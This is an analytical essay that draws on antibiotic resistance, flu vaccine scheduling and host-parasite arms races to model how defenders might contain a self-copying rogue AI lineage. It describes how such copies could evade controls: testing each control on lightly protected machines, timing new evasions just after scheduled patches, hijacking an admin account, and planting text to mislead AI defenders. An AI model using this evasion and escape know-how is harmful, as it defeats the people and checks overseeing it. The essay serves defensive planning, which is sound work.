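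At the rate assumed earlier, a copy with a good graphics processor tests 300 variants in 33 hours. It would need about four days for 900 tests and 339 years for 27 million. But 100,000 copies that divided the work and shared the results could finish all 27 million in 30 hours. A fourth control would extend this to about a year. Testing also puts copies at risk. If one test in 100 led to the loss of a copy, 27 million tests would eliminate 270,000 copies, more than the lineage has. Combining controls should therefore work best if failed attempts harm the lineage and give it little information.

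Controls also have to be independent, and software controls often share a weakness. If one administrator account can switch off three security tools, they provide little more protection than one, because an agent that takes over the account can disable them all, which corresponds to cross-resistance. Combinations of controls may also work less well against a lineage that downloads tools than drug combinations have against tuberculosis, whose bacteria are not known to acquire resistance genes from other bacteria.

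Uneven coverage would matter as much as it does for HIV drugs. Suppose control A runs on 99 per cent of machines, while B and C each run on a random 60 per cent.

| Controls on a machine | Share of machines |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Only A | 15.8% |
| Only B, or only C | 0.5% |
| Two of the three | 47.9% |
| All three | 35.6% |

A variant that evades A gains access to the nearly 16 per cent of machines protected only by A, whereas one that evades B gains hardly any. The lineage would therefore probably overcome A first, although A is the most widely used. Installing A on the last 1 per cent of machines would not change this. Extending B from 60 to 90 per cent of machines would cut the share protected only by A to 4 per cent. As with lamivudine, defenders can best protect the strongest control by improving the others. An agent can also use machines with a single control to test that control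 separately, which cuts the number of tests it needs from 27 million back to 900.

The case against staggered release does not hold when attackers are already using a flaw, because holding back a finished patch until two other controls are ready would leave every machine open in the meantime. Waiting makes more sense for a filter aimed at one lineage, especially if the filter alone would only slow the copies down.

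McClure and Day (2014), in *A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management*, compared making drugs last longer with developing new ones faster. In their simple model, the first tended to be more effective, all else being equal. The model concerns drugs and microbes, but if the same is true of software, it may be worth delaying some remedies to release them together. Defenders would have to weigh any gain against the damage the lineage could do during the delay.

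### Leaving the competition in place

Competition could also affect an AI lineage. Suppose it can reach only 10,000 machines. Ordinary copies run on 9,990 of them, and the other ten run copies that can evade a new control but reproduce 10 per cent less. If defenders do nothing, the number of evading copies falls from ten to about one after 22 generations. If defenders use the control to remove all the ordinary copies at once, and each evading copy leaves 1.5 successors per generation on the vacated machines, the evading copies fill the network in 17 generations, or 23 days.

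Leaving the ordinary copies running would still be risky, because they could do harm, produce new variants and, if the lineage shares notes, learn the evasion themselves. Cancer doctors choose containment mainly when they do not expect a cure, and they can measure the tumour with a blood test. Defenders would need a similarly reliable count of the copies, which would be hard to get if some were hiding.

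After removing a copy from a machine, defenders can also patch the machine so that no copy can return. Doctors lack this option, and a drug that kills ordinary bacteria leaves food and room for resistant ones. If patching worked on 90 per cent of the machines, the evading copies could spread to only about 1,000. Removing copies without securing the machines would give a resistant variant the most room.

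Drugs can raise mutation rates, and weak countermeasures could similarly speed up a rogue AI lineage's adaptation. An agent may search harder for alternatives when it notices its copies disappearing, even if the losses are too small to shrink the lineage. Nobody has measured this in an AI that copies itself.

### Costs that an agent can remove

Evading a control may require extra time or computing power. A copy that avoided a traffic monitor by sending its 4.5-gigabyte model at a tenth of the usual speed would need five hours instead of 30 minutes. For a worm with 33-hour generations, the extra 4.5 hours would lengthen each generation by 14 per cent. For a lineage on television boxes with 30-day generations, the same delay would add only 0.6 per cent. Defenders therefore cannot assume that a control that slows one lineage will slow another by as much.

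A lineage could also reduce the delay from slow sending through something like compensatory evolution. If it found a model that worked as well at a tenth of the size, slow sending would add only 27 minutes, or 1.4 per cent of the worm's generation. An AI agent could look for such a change on purpose, whereas in Levin's bacteria it had to arise by chance. Undoing the evasion might later become difficult if the copies had rewritten other code to depend on it.

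Some evasions might put a lineage at almost no disadvantage from the start. A resistant bacterium usually carries its altered parts all the time, even when no drug is present, but an agent can keep a method in its notes and use it only where it meets the control. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes, so selection against keeping it would be weak. A lineage could keep its method for evading a retired control for as long as its copies passed on the notes.

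Defenders should therefore not expect a lineage to become vulnerable again to a control they have stopped using. They usually have less reason than doctors to stop, because an old patch has no side effects comparable to a drug's and takes little effort to leave in place. Filters are harder to keep when they also block legitimate users.

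## Can a countermeasure on a fixed schedule keep up with a moving target?

A patch can stay in place for years, but defenders have to keep updating a filter or detector aimed at an opponent that changes. Influenza vaccination is the best-documented case of updating on a fixed schedule. In the United States, it reduced the odds of a medical visit for flu by a median of 40 per cent over 21 seasons, with a range of 10 to 60 per cent. In a simple model, average protection depends on the delay between designing a countermeasure and using it, plus half the time between updates. If an opponent can plan around the schedule, protection depends on that delay plus the full time between updates.

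### From choosing strains to vaccinating people

Laboratories in a World Health Organization (WHO) network analyse flu viruses all year. Twice a year, experts review the results and recommend which viruses the next vaccines should contain (WHO, 2026). Strains chosen in February go into the vaccines given in the northern hemisphere from about October, and strains chosen in September go into those given in the southern hemisphere around the following May. Bloom (2026), in *Near-real time mapping of the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza*, puts the delay at about nine months. Manufacturing takes about six of those months, mostly because manufacturers usually grow the virus in hens' eggs.

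Protection also wanes after vaccination. Jill Ferdinands and colleagues estimated in 2017 that US vaccines lost about 7 percentage points of effectiveness a month against H3N2, one of the two subtypes of influenza A that circulate in people. Choosing a better strain can't prevent this, but vaccinating people later can help. England now offers most adults the vaccine from 1 October instead of 1 September, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Influenza in the UK, annual epidemiological report* (2026). At that rate of waning, the later start leaves people about 7 points better protected in December. It is risky, though, because flu sometimes comes early, as it did in 2025, when it began spreading in the second half of October.

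### Measuring how far the virus has moved

Many antibodies that stop flu attach to haemagglutinin, a protein on the virus's surface. Mutations that change this protein let the virus escape some of people's existing antibodies, and their gradual build-up is called antigenic drift. Bloom counts more than 45 changes in H3N2's haemagglutinin over 18 years, or about 2.5 a year.

Laboratories usually measure the effect of these changes with ferrets. They infect a ferret with one strain, take serum (the liquid part of its blood, which contains antibodies) and dilute it in twofold steps. The titre is the highest dilution at which the serum still stops a virus from clumping red blood cells. If a serum has a titre of 320 against the strain that infected the ferret and 40 against another strain, the difference is eightfold, or log₂(320/40) = 3 units of antigenic distance. UKHSA counts a virus as similar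 to the vaccine strain if the titres are within a fourfold range, which is two units.

Subclade K, a branch of H3N2 influenza, spread around the world in late 2025. In WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), serum raised against that winter's vaccine strain had a titre of 320 against the strain itself, but 40 or less against all six recent subclade K viruses in the comparison. In England, UKHSA found that only 13 of 293 H3N2 viruses were similar to the vaccine strain.

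### Effectiveness by season

Researchers estimate a flu vaccine's effectiveness by comparing patients with respiratory illness who test positive for flu with those who test negative. If vaccination is less common among the positive patients, the vaccine has probably protected people. The table gives the US figures from CDC's *Past Seasons' Vaccine Effectiveness Estimates*.

| Season | Effectiveness | 95% confidence interval |
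|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 19% | 10 to 27 |
| 2015–16 | 48% | 41 to 55 |
| 2016–17 | 40% | 32 to 46 |
| 2017–18 | 38% | 31 to 43 |
| 2018–19 | 29% | 21 to 35 |
| 2019–20 | 39% | 32 to 44 |
| 2020–21 | no estimate (too little flu) | |
| 2021–22 | 36% | 21 to 48 |
| 2022–23 | 30% | −9 to 54 |
| 2023–24 | 44% | 36 to 51 |
| 2024–25 | 56% (preliminary) | 54 to 58 |
| 2025–26 | 36% (preliminary) | 33 to 39 |

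The last two figures come from a much larger set of medical records than the earlier ones, so they aren't strictly comparable. Maloney, Reeves and colleagues (2026) report estimates for 2025–26 from both sources in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*. The 36 per cent is their highest estimate for people of all ages, and the lowest, 24 per cent, apparently comes from the older network of clinics. By the lower figure, 2025–26 was one of the worse seasons in the table.

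Effectiveness varies as much with age as with the season. In the UK in 2025–26, effectiveness against visits to a family doctor ranged from 21 per cent in people aged 65 and over to 52 per cent in children. Against hospitalisation, it was 29 per cent in the older group and 68 per cent in children.

### Two variants that arrived after the choice

In both 2014 and 2025, laboratories noticed an important H3N2 variant shortly after WHO chose the Northern Hemisphere vaccine. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) is dated 28 February, and Maloney and colleagues say that CDC first identified the 2025 variant, subclade K, that June.

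| | 2014–15 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO chooses the northern strains | February 2014 | February 2025 |
| Laboratories notice the variant | March 2014 | June 2025 |
| WHO updates the northern H3N2 strain | February 2015 | February 2026 |
| People start to receive the updated vaccine | autumn 2015 | autumn 2026 |
| Time from noticing the variant to the updated vaccine | about 18 months | about 16 months |
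| US effectiveness in the mismatched season | 19% | 36% |

In 2014–15, the flu vaccine was only about 6 per cent effective against H3N2, a result that could have been due to chance. UKHSA estimates that flu caused 33,281 deaths in England that winter, the most of any season since 2012.

Many scientists expected subclade K to be similarly bad. It differs from the branch that included the vaccine strain by nine characteristic changes in haemagglutinin, which would take more than three years to accumulate at the average pace. Yet flu caused an estimated 3,798 deaths in England in 2025–26, fewer than in either of the two previous seasons. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (2026) found that vaccines were 25 to 45 per cent effective across Europe, about the same as in other years.

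The ferret tests seem to have overstated the danger because laboratory ferrets have usually met only one strain of flu, while most adults have met many. In *Assessment of human immunity to A/H3N2 influenza subclade K during 2025 emergence*, Harvey, Welsh and colleagues tested serum from 243 people and found that people of all ages already had some antibodies that worked against subclade K, and that the mismatched vaccine increased them. WHO's own tests on human serum found significantly lower titres against many recent H3N2 viruses than against the vaccine strain. The two results are compatible because a vaccine can raise antibodies against a new variant, but less than against its own strain.

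Averages can mislead here too. Bloom reports that flu strains grew faster when a larger fraction of people had low antibody titres against them, but titres in serum pooled from everyone did not predict growth. By analogy, defenders assessing a new variant of a rogue AI lineage might learn more from the share of machines it can get into than from machines' average resistance to it.

### Delay, prediction and eggs

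A vaccine can miss its target because of delay, a wrong prediction, or a production problem. Delay is the cause if the variant was unknown when WHO chose the strains, as in 2014 and in February 2025. The prediction was wrong if the variant was already circulating and the experts chose a different one. Production is the cause if they chose well but the manufactured virus differs from the one they chose.

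More time doesn't guarantee a better prediction. In 2019 WHO postponed its choice of H3N2 strain by a month to gather more data, then picked one from a branch that other H3N2 viruses soon outnumbered. WHO came closer in September 2025 with its choice for the southern hemisphere. Subclade K had been known for three months, but WHO chose a strain from its parent branch. Serum against that strain still recognised many subclade K viruses well. PAHO's *REVELAC-i Influenza Vaccine effectiveness Report* (2026) puts vaccine effectiveness against hospitalisation in six Latin American and Caribbean countries at 37 per cent in the middle of the 2026 season, so the closer match brought no obvious large gain in protection.

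Production causes problems because the virus adapts to the eggs it is grown in. WHO's February 2026 report describes a branch of influenza B that has gained a site where a sugar molecule can attach to haemagglutinin, but every available egg-grown version had lost that site. Ferret serum against the egg-grown viruses recognised the circulating ones less well than serum against cell-grown viruses did. WHO therefore recommends different versions for egg-based and cell-based vaccines, but the egg-grown version still lacks the site. A software equivalent would be a detector that starts missing variants once engineers compress it to run on cheap devices.

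### Better forecasts and faster production

Forecasting models have done well on past data. Wenxian Shi and colleagues reported in 2025 that VaxSeer, an AI model developed at MIT, would have chosen a better H3N2 strain than WHO in nine of ten past seasons, judged by an estimate of how well each vaccine covered the viruses that later circulated. No trial has yet compared vaccines based on the two sets of choices. Forecasts are more accurate over shorter periods, so reducing the delay also improves prediction.

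mRNA vaccines could shorten the delay in updating a vaccine because manufacturers need only the virus's genetic sequence and don't have to grow the virus in eggs. In 2022, US regulators asked for COVID-19 boosters against new Omicron variants at the end of June and authorised them two months later, on 31 August.

The large trials of mRNA flu vaccines have measured their effectiveness, but not the benefit of choosing strains later. In Moderna's trial of about 40,000 people aged 50 and over, the mRNA group had 26.6 per cent fewer cases than the group given a standard vaccine. If the standard vaccine was 40 per cent effective, the mRNA vaccine was about 56 per cent effective. Pfizer reported 34.5 per cent fewer cases in about 18,000 younger adults. Both companies used strains chosen on the usual timetable, so any gain from choosing them later would be additional.

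Faster measurement is already possible. For the September 2026 meeting, Bloom's group tested 78 H3N2 strains against more than 200 human serum samples collected between April and June. The lowest titres were against new variants of subclade K with changes in a part of haemagglutinin that had not changed in the original subclade K. The virus was changing again before most people in the northern hemisphere could get a vaccine against subclade K. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that WHO kept its existing subclade K strain for 2027.

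### Delay plus half the interval

Suppose a vaccine would give protection P₀ on the day experts choose its strain, and that this falls by k percentage points a month as the virus drifts. People start using the vaccine after a delay of D months and use it for T months, until the next one replaces it. The strain is D months old at the start and D + T months old at the end, so its average age is D + T/2, and

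average protection = P₀ − k(D + T/2).

The table uses P₀ = 70 per cent and k = 2 points a month. These values are invented, and were chosen so that the present timetable gives 40 per cent, the US median.

| Delay | Interval between updates | Average protection | Protection just before the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12 months | 40% | 28% |
| 9 months | 6 months | 46% | 40% |
| 9 months | continuous updates | 52% | 52% |
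| 3 months | 12 months | 52% | 40% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 58% | 52% |

Cutting the delay by one month helps as much as cutting the interval between updates by two months. Continuous updating with a nine-month delay is no better on average than yearly updating with a three-month delay. The case for shortening the delay is even stronger for flu, because most infections occur in a single winter season and a second update in summer would protect few people.

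Real drift often comes in jumps, but a similar calculation applies. If a variant appears at a random time, the next choice of strains comes T/2 later on average, and the vaccine reaches people D after that. With the present timetable, the total delay is 15 months, close to the 16 and 18 months in the two cases above.

### Patches and detectors

Microsoft releases most of its security patches once a month. A patch finished at a random time waits 15 days on average for the next release, and organisations then take a median of 43 days to install it fully. The total is 58 days, or 42 generations of Guan and colleagues' worm. Weekly releases would cut the total to 46.5 days, while halving the installation time instead would cut it to 36.5.

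A patch keeps blocking the flaw it was made for, but a detector trained on examples of a lineage's behaviour becomes less accurate as the lineage changes, much as a vaccine loses protection. Suppose a detector can catch 95 per cent of new copies before they reproduce, and that this share falls by half a percentage point with each generation after engineers collect its training data. Training and installing the detector takes a month, and engineers replace it every three months.

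The same replacement schedule can be fast enough for one lineage and too slow for another. The detector would catch 94 per cent of copies on average against television boxes with 30-day generations. The worm goes through about 22 generations a month, so against it the detector would lose 11 percentage points a month, catching 67.5 per cent of copies on average and 51 per cent just before its replacement.

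A detector that becomes outdated before its next update may still eliminate a worm lineage if it catches enough copies when new. Suppose each copy would leave three successors if none were caught. The lineage would shrink for about seven weeks after each update and could then grow for six. But by the end of the seven weeks, 100,000 copies would have fallen to one or two, and the lineage would probably die out. If the detector had caught only 80 per cent of copies at the start, the lineage would shrink for just six days before growing again.

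Flu vaccination resembles the weaker detector because it leaves plenty of virus to keep evolving. Just under half of Americans were vaccinated in 2025–26, and the vaccine was 36 per cent effective, so it directly prevented only about a sixth of cases.

### When the opponent knows the date

The 2014 variant turned up about a month after WHO's choice by chance, but an AI agent could time its changes deliberately by looking up the dates or noticing when its machines receive updates. A new method of evasion held back until just after an update would work for D + T instead of D + T/2. That is 73 days instead of 58 for the monthly patches, and four months instead of two and a half for the three-monthly detector.

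Human attackers already take advantage of Microsoft's monthly patch schedule. Security staff call the day after each release "Exploit Wednesday", partly because attackers study the new patches to find flaws they can still exploit on machines that haven't installed them.

A lineage would have to coordinate to hold back a new evasion until the right moment. Natural selection alone would favour copies that use it at once, because they leave more successors than copies that wait. Copies that agreed on a date would also have to accept losses until then, and any copy that broke the agreement could reveal the method to defenders early.

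Making the dates unpredictable would do little against such an opponent. If the gap between patches varied evenly between 15 and 45 days, an agent that acted as soon as it saw an update would still have an average of 30 days until the next one. A variant that appeared at a random time would wait an average of 16 days, compared with 15 with a fixed 30-day gap, because it would be more likely to appear during a long gap.

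Emergency updates work better because they don't have to wait for the next scheduled date, though they still take time to produce and install. In 2009, manufacturers made a separate vaccine against a new pandemic flu virus outside the usual cycle. Scientists identified the virus in April, and Americans began receiving the vaccine in October.

Regular release dates let organisations plan ahead, so they may install patches sooner. Releasing patches monthly instead of as soon as they are ready adds 15 days to the average wait, so a monthly schedule reduces the total delay only if it shortens installation by more than 15 days. Against a lineage that times its changes to the release dates, it would have to shorten installation by more than 30 days.

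## Can automated defences match the pace?

Automated systems can now write a fix for a software flaw in under an hour, but human speed still limits most of the countermeasure cycle. By early November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged about 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and developers had fixed 629. How much this delay matters depends on how fast the opponent spreads. Only machines can react in time to a worm that doubles every few minutes, but people might contain a lineage that doubles every few days if they notice it early.

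### Twenty minutes to stop Code Red

In 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated how quickly defenders would have to act to contain a worm like Code Red. They used a standard model of epidemics. If i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i).

Here β is the rate at which an infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. For a worm that tries internet addresses at random, β = rN ÷ 2³², where r is the number of addresses it tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of possible addresses. With ten attempts a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, an infected machine reaches a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, and the infection at first doubles every 14 minutes. (The real Code Red took 37.)

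Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of blocking the worm: blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from each infected machine that defenders find, and content filtering, which blocks anything containing the worm's code, whichever machine sent it. If every network took part, blacklisting kept infections below 1 per cent only when defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. An infected machine also takes 20 minutes on average to find its next victim, so blacklisting works when each copy leaves fewer than one successor. Content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began, because a single update then stopped every copy.

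Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, defenders had to start blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18 to keep infections to 10 per cent. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

Which networks took part also mattered. With the two-hour filter, a worm like Code Red could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75 per cent of customer networks used it. When only the 40 best-connected internet providers used the filter, the worm infected less than 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through them. But if the worm made 100 attempts a second, even 100 providers reacting within one second could not keep it below 18 per cent, because it spread through the 1 per cent or so of routes that they did not cover.

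### Days instead of minutes

In this model, defenders have twice as long to respond if a worm takes twice as long to double. The table shows the same thresholds for slower lineages, assuming 360,000 vulnerable machines and complete coverage.

| Doubling time | Block each copy within | Start filtering all copies within |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes (simulated Code Red) | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 2 days | 2.9 days | 17 days |
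| 4 days | 5.8 days | 35 days |
| 10 days | 14 days | 87 days |

If defenders noticed a four-day lineage after 14 days, the median detection time for intruders, they would have three weeks left to identify it, write a filter and persuade network operators to use it. That seems achievable without much automation. With a two-day lineage, they would have only three days.

The filtering column may be too generous for an AI lineage. Moore and colleagues point out that if every copy of a worm looks different, each needs its own filter, so filtering works no better than blacklisting. The worm built by Guan and colleagues works out a new attack for each target, so a filter would have to recognise something its copies still share, such as the transfer of a particular model's weights. Otherwise defenders would have to meet the deadlines for blocking individual copies, and 14 days is too slow for every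 lineage except the ten-day one.

Gaps in coverage should matter less against a slow lineage. Suppose filters cover 98.9 per cent of routes between vulnerable machines, as the 100 providers did, and the gaps are spread evenly. The simulated Code Red would still double every 21 hours, but a four-day lineage would take a year. (Machines on the same local network could infect one another faster, because their traffic would never cross a filter.)

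Moore and colleagues describe an automatic limit on how often a machine may contact new addresses, which could slow older worms up to tenfold with little inconvenience to legitimate users. It would probably do little against a rogue AI agent, which spends most of its time running its model and so may rarely reach the limit.

### What AI defenders can do

The best controlled test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote fixes for 11. A fix took 45 minutes on average, and a completed task cost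 about $152. The whole final used $359,000 of computing and model time, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

The systems were less reliable than these totals suggest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. Among five teams, the share of submitted fixes that were correct ranged from 23 to 100 per cent.

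Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, both using a model from early 2025. The agents produced fixes that passed every automatic check for 53 and 57 of the 63 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 and 26 of these, respectively. Some of the rejected fixes only hid the crash, and others introduced new faults. Running both agents cost $341, while checking their work took two person-weeks. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but their fixes still need checking.

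AI companies have since applied the same methods on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, each reviewed by a person. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the full release of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits for finding flaws, repairing them and proving that the repairs work, and keeps actions under human control.

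Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is much higher.

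Published records show a similar surge. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws announced by 21 major software organisations in July, roughly five times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Some of the rise may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws.

### Thirty-eight thousand findings and 629 fixes

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

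| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the developers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

More than half of the reported flaws went to developers without outside review. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report, and that fixes may not be widely installed.

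*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It reports that Anthropic's public ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. The figure of 15 may be too low, because the ledger lists 217 fixes in all, while Anthropic's totals show 629. VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another Anthropic finding.

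VulnCheck's evidence on quality is harder to dismiss. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. Six were minor, and nine were awaiting a decision. Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

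Even without the disputed figures, developers are fixing flaws more slowly than new ones are being found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged this in May, when developers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some developers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August.

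### Where the time still goes

The next table divides the countermeasure cycle into smaller steps and adds the search for flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

| Step | Does automation shorten it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Greatly | Several Glasswing partners became more than ten times as fast |
| Noticing an intruder | Partly | OpenAI's monitor raised an alert in June 2026, but staff let the test continue |
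| Diagnosing the attack | Yes | Hugging Face needed hours instead of days |
| Writing a fix | Greatly | 45 minutes in DARPA's final |
| Checking the fix | Partly | Reviewers rejected 38 and 46 per cent of fixes that passed automatic checks |
| Approving and releasing it | Little so far | Developers have fixed 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported |
| Installing it | Little so far | The median for a full fix was 43 days in 2025 |
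| Getting legal authority | No sign of it | Courts still have to approve each operation |

In the earlier example of an 80-day cycle, cutting detection, diagnosis and repair to nothing would still leave 43 days for installation.

The delays are shortest where one organisation controls both the software and its updates. Companies using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, which updates itself on most users' machines.

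Defenders can sometimes protect machines before their owners install anything. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort, reported in October, to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many sites, and other companies helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. A company like Cloudflare can filter attacks on many machines at once, as the large providers do in Moore and colleagues' simulations.

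For household devices that never get updates, internet providers could isolate the owner's connection. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) discusses a proposal by Microsoft's Scott Charney that providers quarantine infected computers, clean them and let them back online. The Dutch provider mentioned earlier has since shown that quarantine can work against Mirai. The technology is old, and it is harder to decide who may order a quarantine and who pays for the support calls.

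Getting legal authority can take far longer than the technical work. The FBI used nine court warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to remove the PlugX malware from about 4,200 US computers, although PlugX already contained a command to delete itself. Automation might help prepare warrant applications, but a US court's authority stops at the border, and copies of a lineage could be in dozens of countries.

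### The case for defenders

Defenders have more computing power than any plausible lineage. At $152 per task, OpenAI's $1 billion in credits would pay for about 6.6 million tasks like those in DARPA's final. But open-source developers already receive more reports than they can handle, so extra computing power would help most in checking and installing fixes.

Defenders also get the best models first. In one test of 50 cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for people approved for defensive work. They blocked none for approved security testers, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for them. A lineage built on an open-weight model faces no such safeguards, but its model may be two to five months behind the best ones. That gives defenders time for one to three 43-day rounds of patching, though this doesn't help devices that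 never get patches. In June, Anthropic wrote that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking abilities were "around the corner".

Companies can search the source code of their private software, which a lineage cannot read, but they have no such advantage with open-source software. Two security companies found the PHP flaws independently, so an attacker with similar tools could probably have found them too.

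### The case against them

Defenders can stop a lineage from growing without securing every machine, even though an attacker needs only one weakness for a single break-in. If each copy would leave R₀ successors when every machine was vulnerable, securing a random share of more than 1 − 1/R₀ of machines brings the number of successors per copy below one. That share is just over two-thirds for R₀ = 3 and just over 90 per cent for R₀ = 10. The 91 per cent that organisations eventually patch would therefore be enough for any R₀ below 11. R₀ might be higher for a copy that can search for a long time without being noticed, which is another reason for early detection.

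False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose a detector checks ten million machines, of which 1,000 run a copy. It catches 99 per cent of copies and wrongly flags one clean machine in 1,000. It would flag 990 copies and about 10,000 clean machines, so an automatic quarantine would cut off about ten clean machines for every copy. Having people check each alarm instead, at ten minutes each, would occupy about 230 of them for a day. A second test with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about ten, but only if the two tests' errors were independent.

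The objection that the same models also help attackers is partly right. Epoch AI notes that models of the kind now used to find flaws have also broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Publishing more flaws could also help a rogue lineage in the short run. Guan and colleagues' worm exploited three flaws newer than its model by reading public advisories about them, so after each announcement defenders have to install the fix before an attacker uses the flaw. Yet VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Human attackers have apparently made little use of the rest so far, but an agent that can turn an advisory into a working attack by itself might use more of them.

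On this evidence, automation favours defenders in browsers, cloud services and other software that its owners can update centrally. It helps defenders much less with television boxes and old routers, where Zhou and Freeman think a lineage might live.

### When an automatic response causes the damage

A defence that can change millions of machines within minutes can also break them just as quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its detection software and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

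Releasing an update to a few machines first would catch most such faults but cause some delay. A worm that doubles every 14 minutes could infect every vulnerable machine during a one-day trial, but a lineage that doubles every four days would grow by only 19 per cent. Defenders facing a lineage that slow can usually accept the delay.

Attackers may also manipulate an automatic defender. A lineage could make harmless machines look infected so that the defender blocked them, or plant text intended to mislead an AI model that examined its files. In 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing an instruction for AI tools to report it as harmless, though this failed against the models Check Point tested. A defender with permission to install software on every machine is also an attractive target, because an agent that took it over would gain access to them all.

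Defences built on the same model are likely to miss the same things. Zhang and colleagues tested two repair agents that were built differently but used the same model. One correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws and the other fixed 33, but they fixed only 36 different flaws between them. If their successes had been independent, the combined total would have been about 48. Some of the overlap must come from flaws that are harder for any model, so the difference overstates the effect of sharing a model.

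Whether a rogue AI lineage grows could depend on how often automated detectors miss the same copies. Suppose each copy would leave three successors if nothing stopped it, and each of three detectors misses 40 per cent of new copies. If the detectors miss copies independently of one another, 6.4 per cent get past all three, and each copy leaves 0.19 successors on average, so the lineage shrinks. If all three miss the same copies, 40 per cent get through, and each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average, so the lineage grows.

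Automation also makes it easier to switch controls too often, which can let a population grow, as in Cadotte's example of alternating controls. Software that changed its settings every day might switch fast enough to have this effect on a worm with 33-hour generations. Cadotte proves a limit on expected total harm that holds even when a program chooses controls based on what it observes, if every control shrinks the same weighted total of copies. Defenders would have to check this condition for each control before letting software choose among them.

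## Who gains when both sides keep escalating?

When two opponents keep adapting to each other, the one that changes faster does not always win. In one experiment, a virus accumulated mutations almost four times as fast as the bacteria it infected, yet by the end it multiplied far less well on them than it had at the start. A rogue AI copy has more at stake in each encounter than the owner of an infected machine, which can strengthen selection for evasion. But people can choose to spend more on defence, and eliminating a lineage may depend on whether they keep spending once it is rare.

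### Two meanings of the Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen tried to explain why groups of species in the fossil record seemed equally likely to die out however long they had existed. Older groups had had more time to adapt, but he suggested that their competitors, predators and parasites kept evolving too, so each improvement only made up for improvements in other species. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues note in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that researchers have questioned the fossil evidence, but that the idea of enemies driving each other's evolution has been hugely influential.

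Biologists now use "Red Queen dynamics" for two patterns, as *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* explains. In an arms race, both sides escalate as hosts come to resist more parasites and parasites come to infect more hosts. Each improvement sweeps through its population. In fluctuating selection, neither side improves overall. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage. A rare type then becomes common, the parasites adapt to it, and it loses its advantage.

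An AI lineage could fluctuate in this way if defenders always targeted its most common model. Suppose 90 per cent of copies run model A and 10 per cent run model B. With a detector aimed at A, each copy of A leaves an average of 0.8 successors, while each copy of B leaves 1.2. B makes up half the lineage after 5.4 generations, which is about a week at the 33 hours per generation of Guan and colleagues' worm. If defenders need 30 days to build a detector for B, nearly every copy will be running B by then, and the lineage will be five times its original size.

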